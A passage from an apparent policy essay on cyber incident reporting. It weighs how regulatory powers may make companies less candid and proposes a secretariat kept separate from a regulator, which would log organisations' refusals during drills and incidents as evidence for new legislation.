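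Powers can also make companies less candid. Piper Alderman notes that the Australian announcement does not address whether the government may use information from incident reports for other purposes. The cross-agency review of the Medicare breach recommended exploring protections for people who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, so officials may address this as they draft the law. Until they do, a company's lawyers have reason to keep each notice short. Telecommunications companies were similarly wary of CISA when it supported the Cyber Safety Review Board.

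Organisations could have both a secretariat and a regulator if the two had separate staff. Responders would exchange indicators through the secretariat, and the regulator could not use the secretariat's records to punish the company that supplied them. The regulator would receive formal reports and could still demand a company's original logs, so no one could hide evidence by sending it to the secretariat first. This requires a law, because a contract among companies cannot limit what a regulator or a court may request.

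The secretariat could meanwhile collect evidence on whether new powers are needed. It would record each request that an organisation refused during a drill or a real incident, along with the delay and the reason. If cloud providers refuse because their contracts with customers forbid them to freeze an account, they can change the contracts. If a developer repeatedly refuses to stop its agents or hand over records because doing so would expose its own mistakes, further drills are unlikely to change its mind. A legislature could then consider those specific refusals when deciding which powers to grant.
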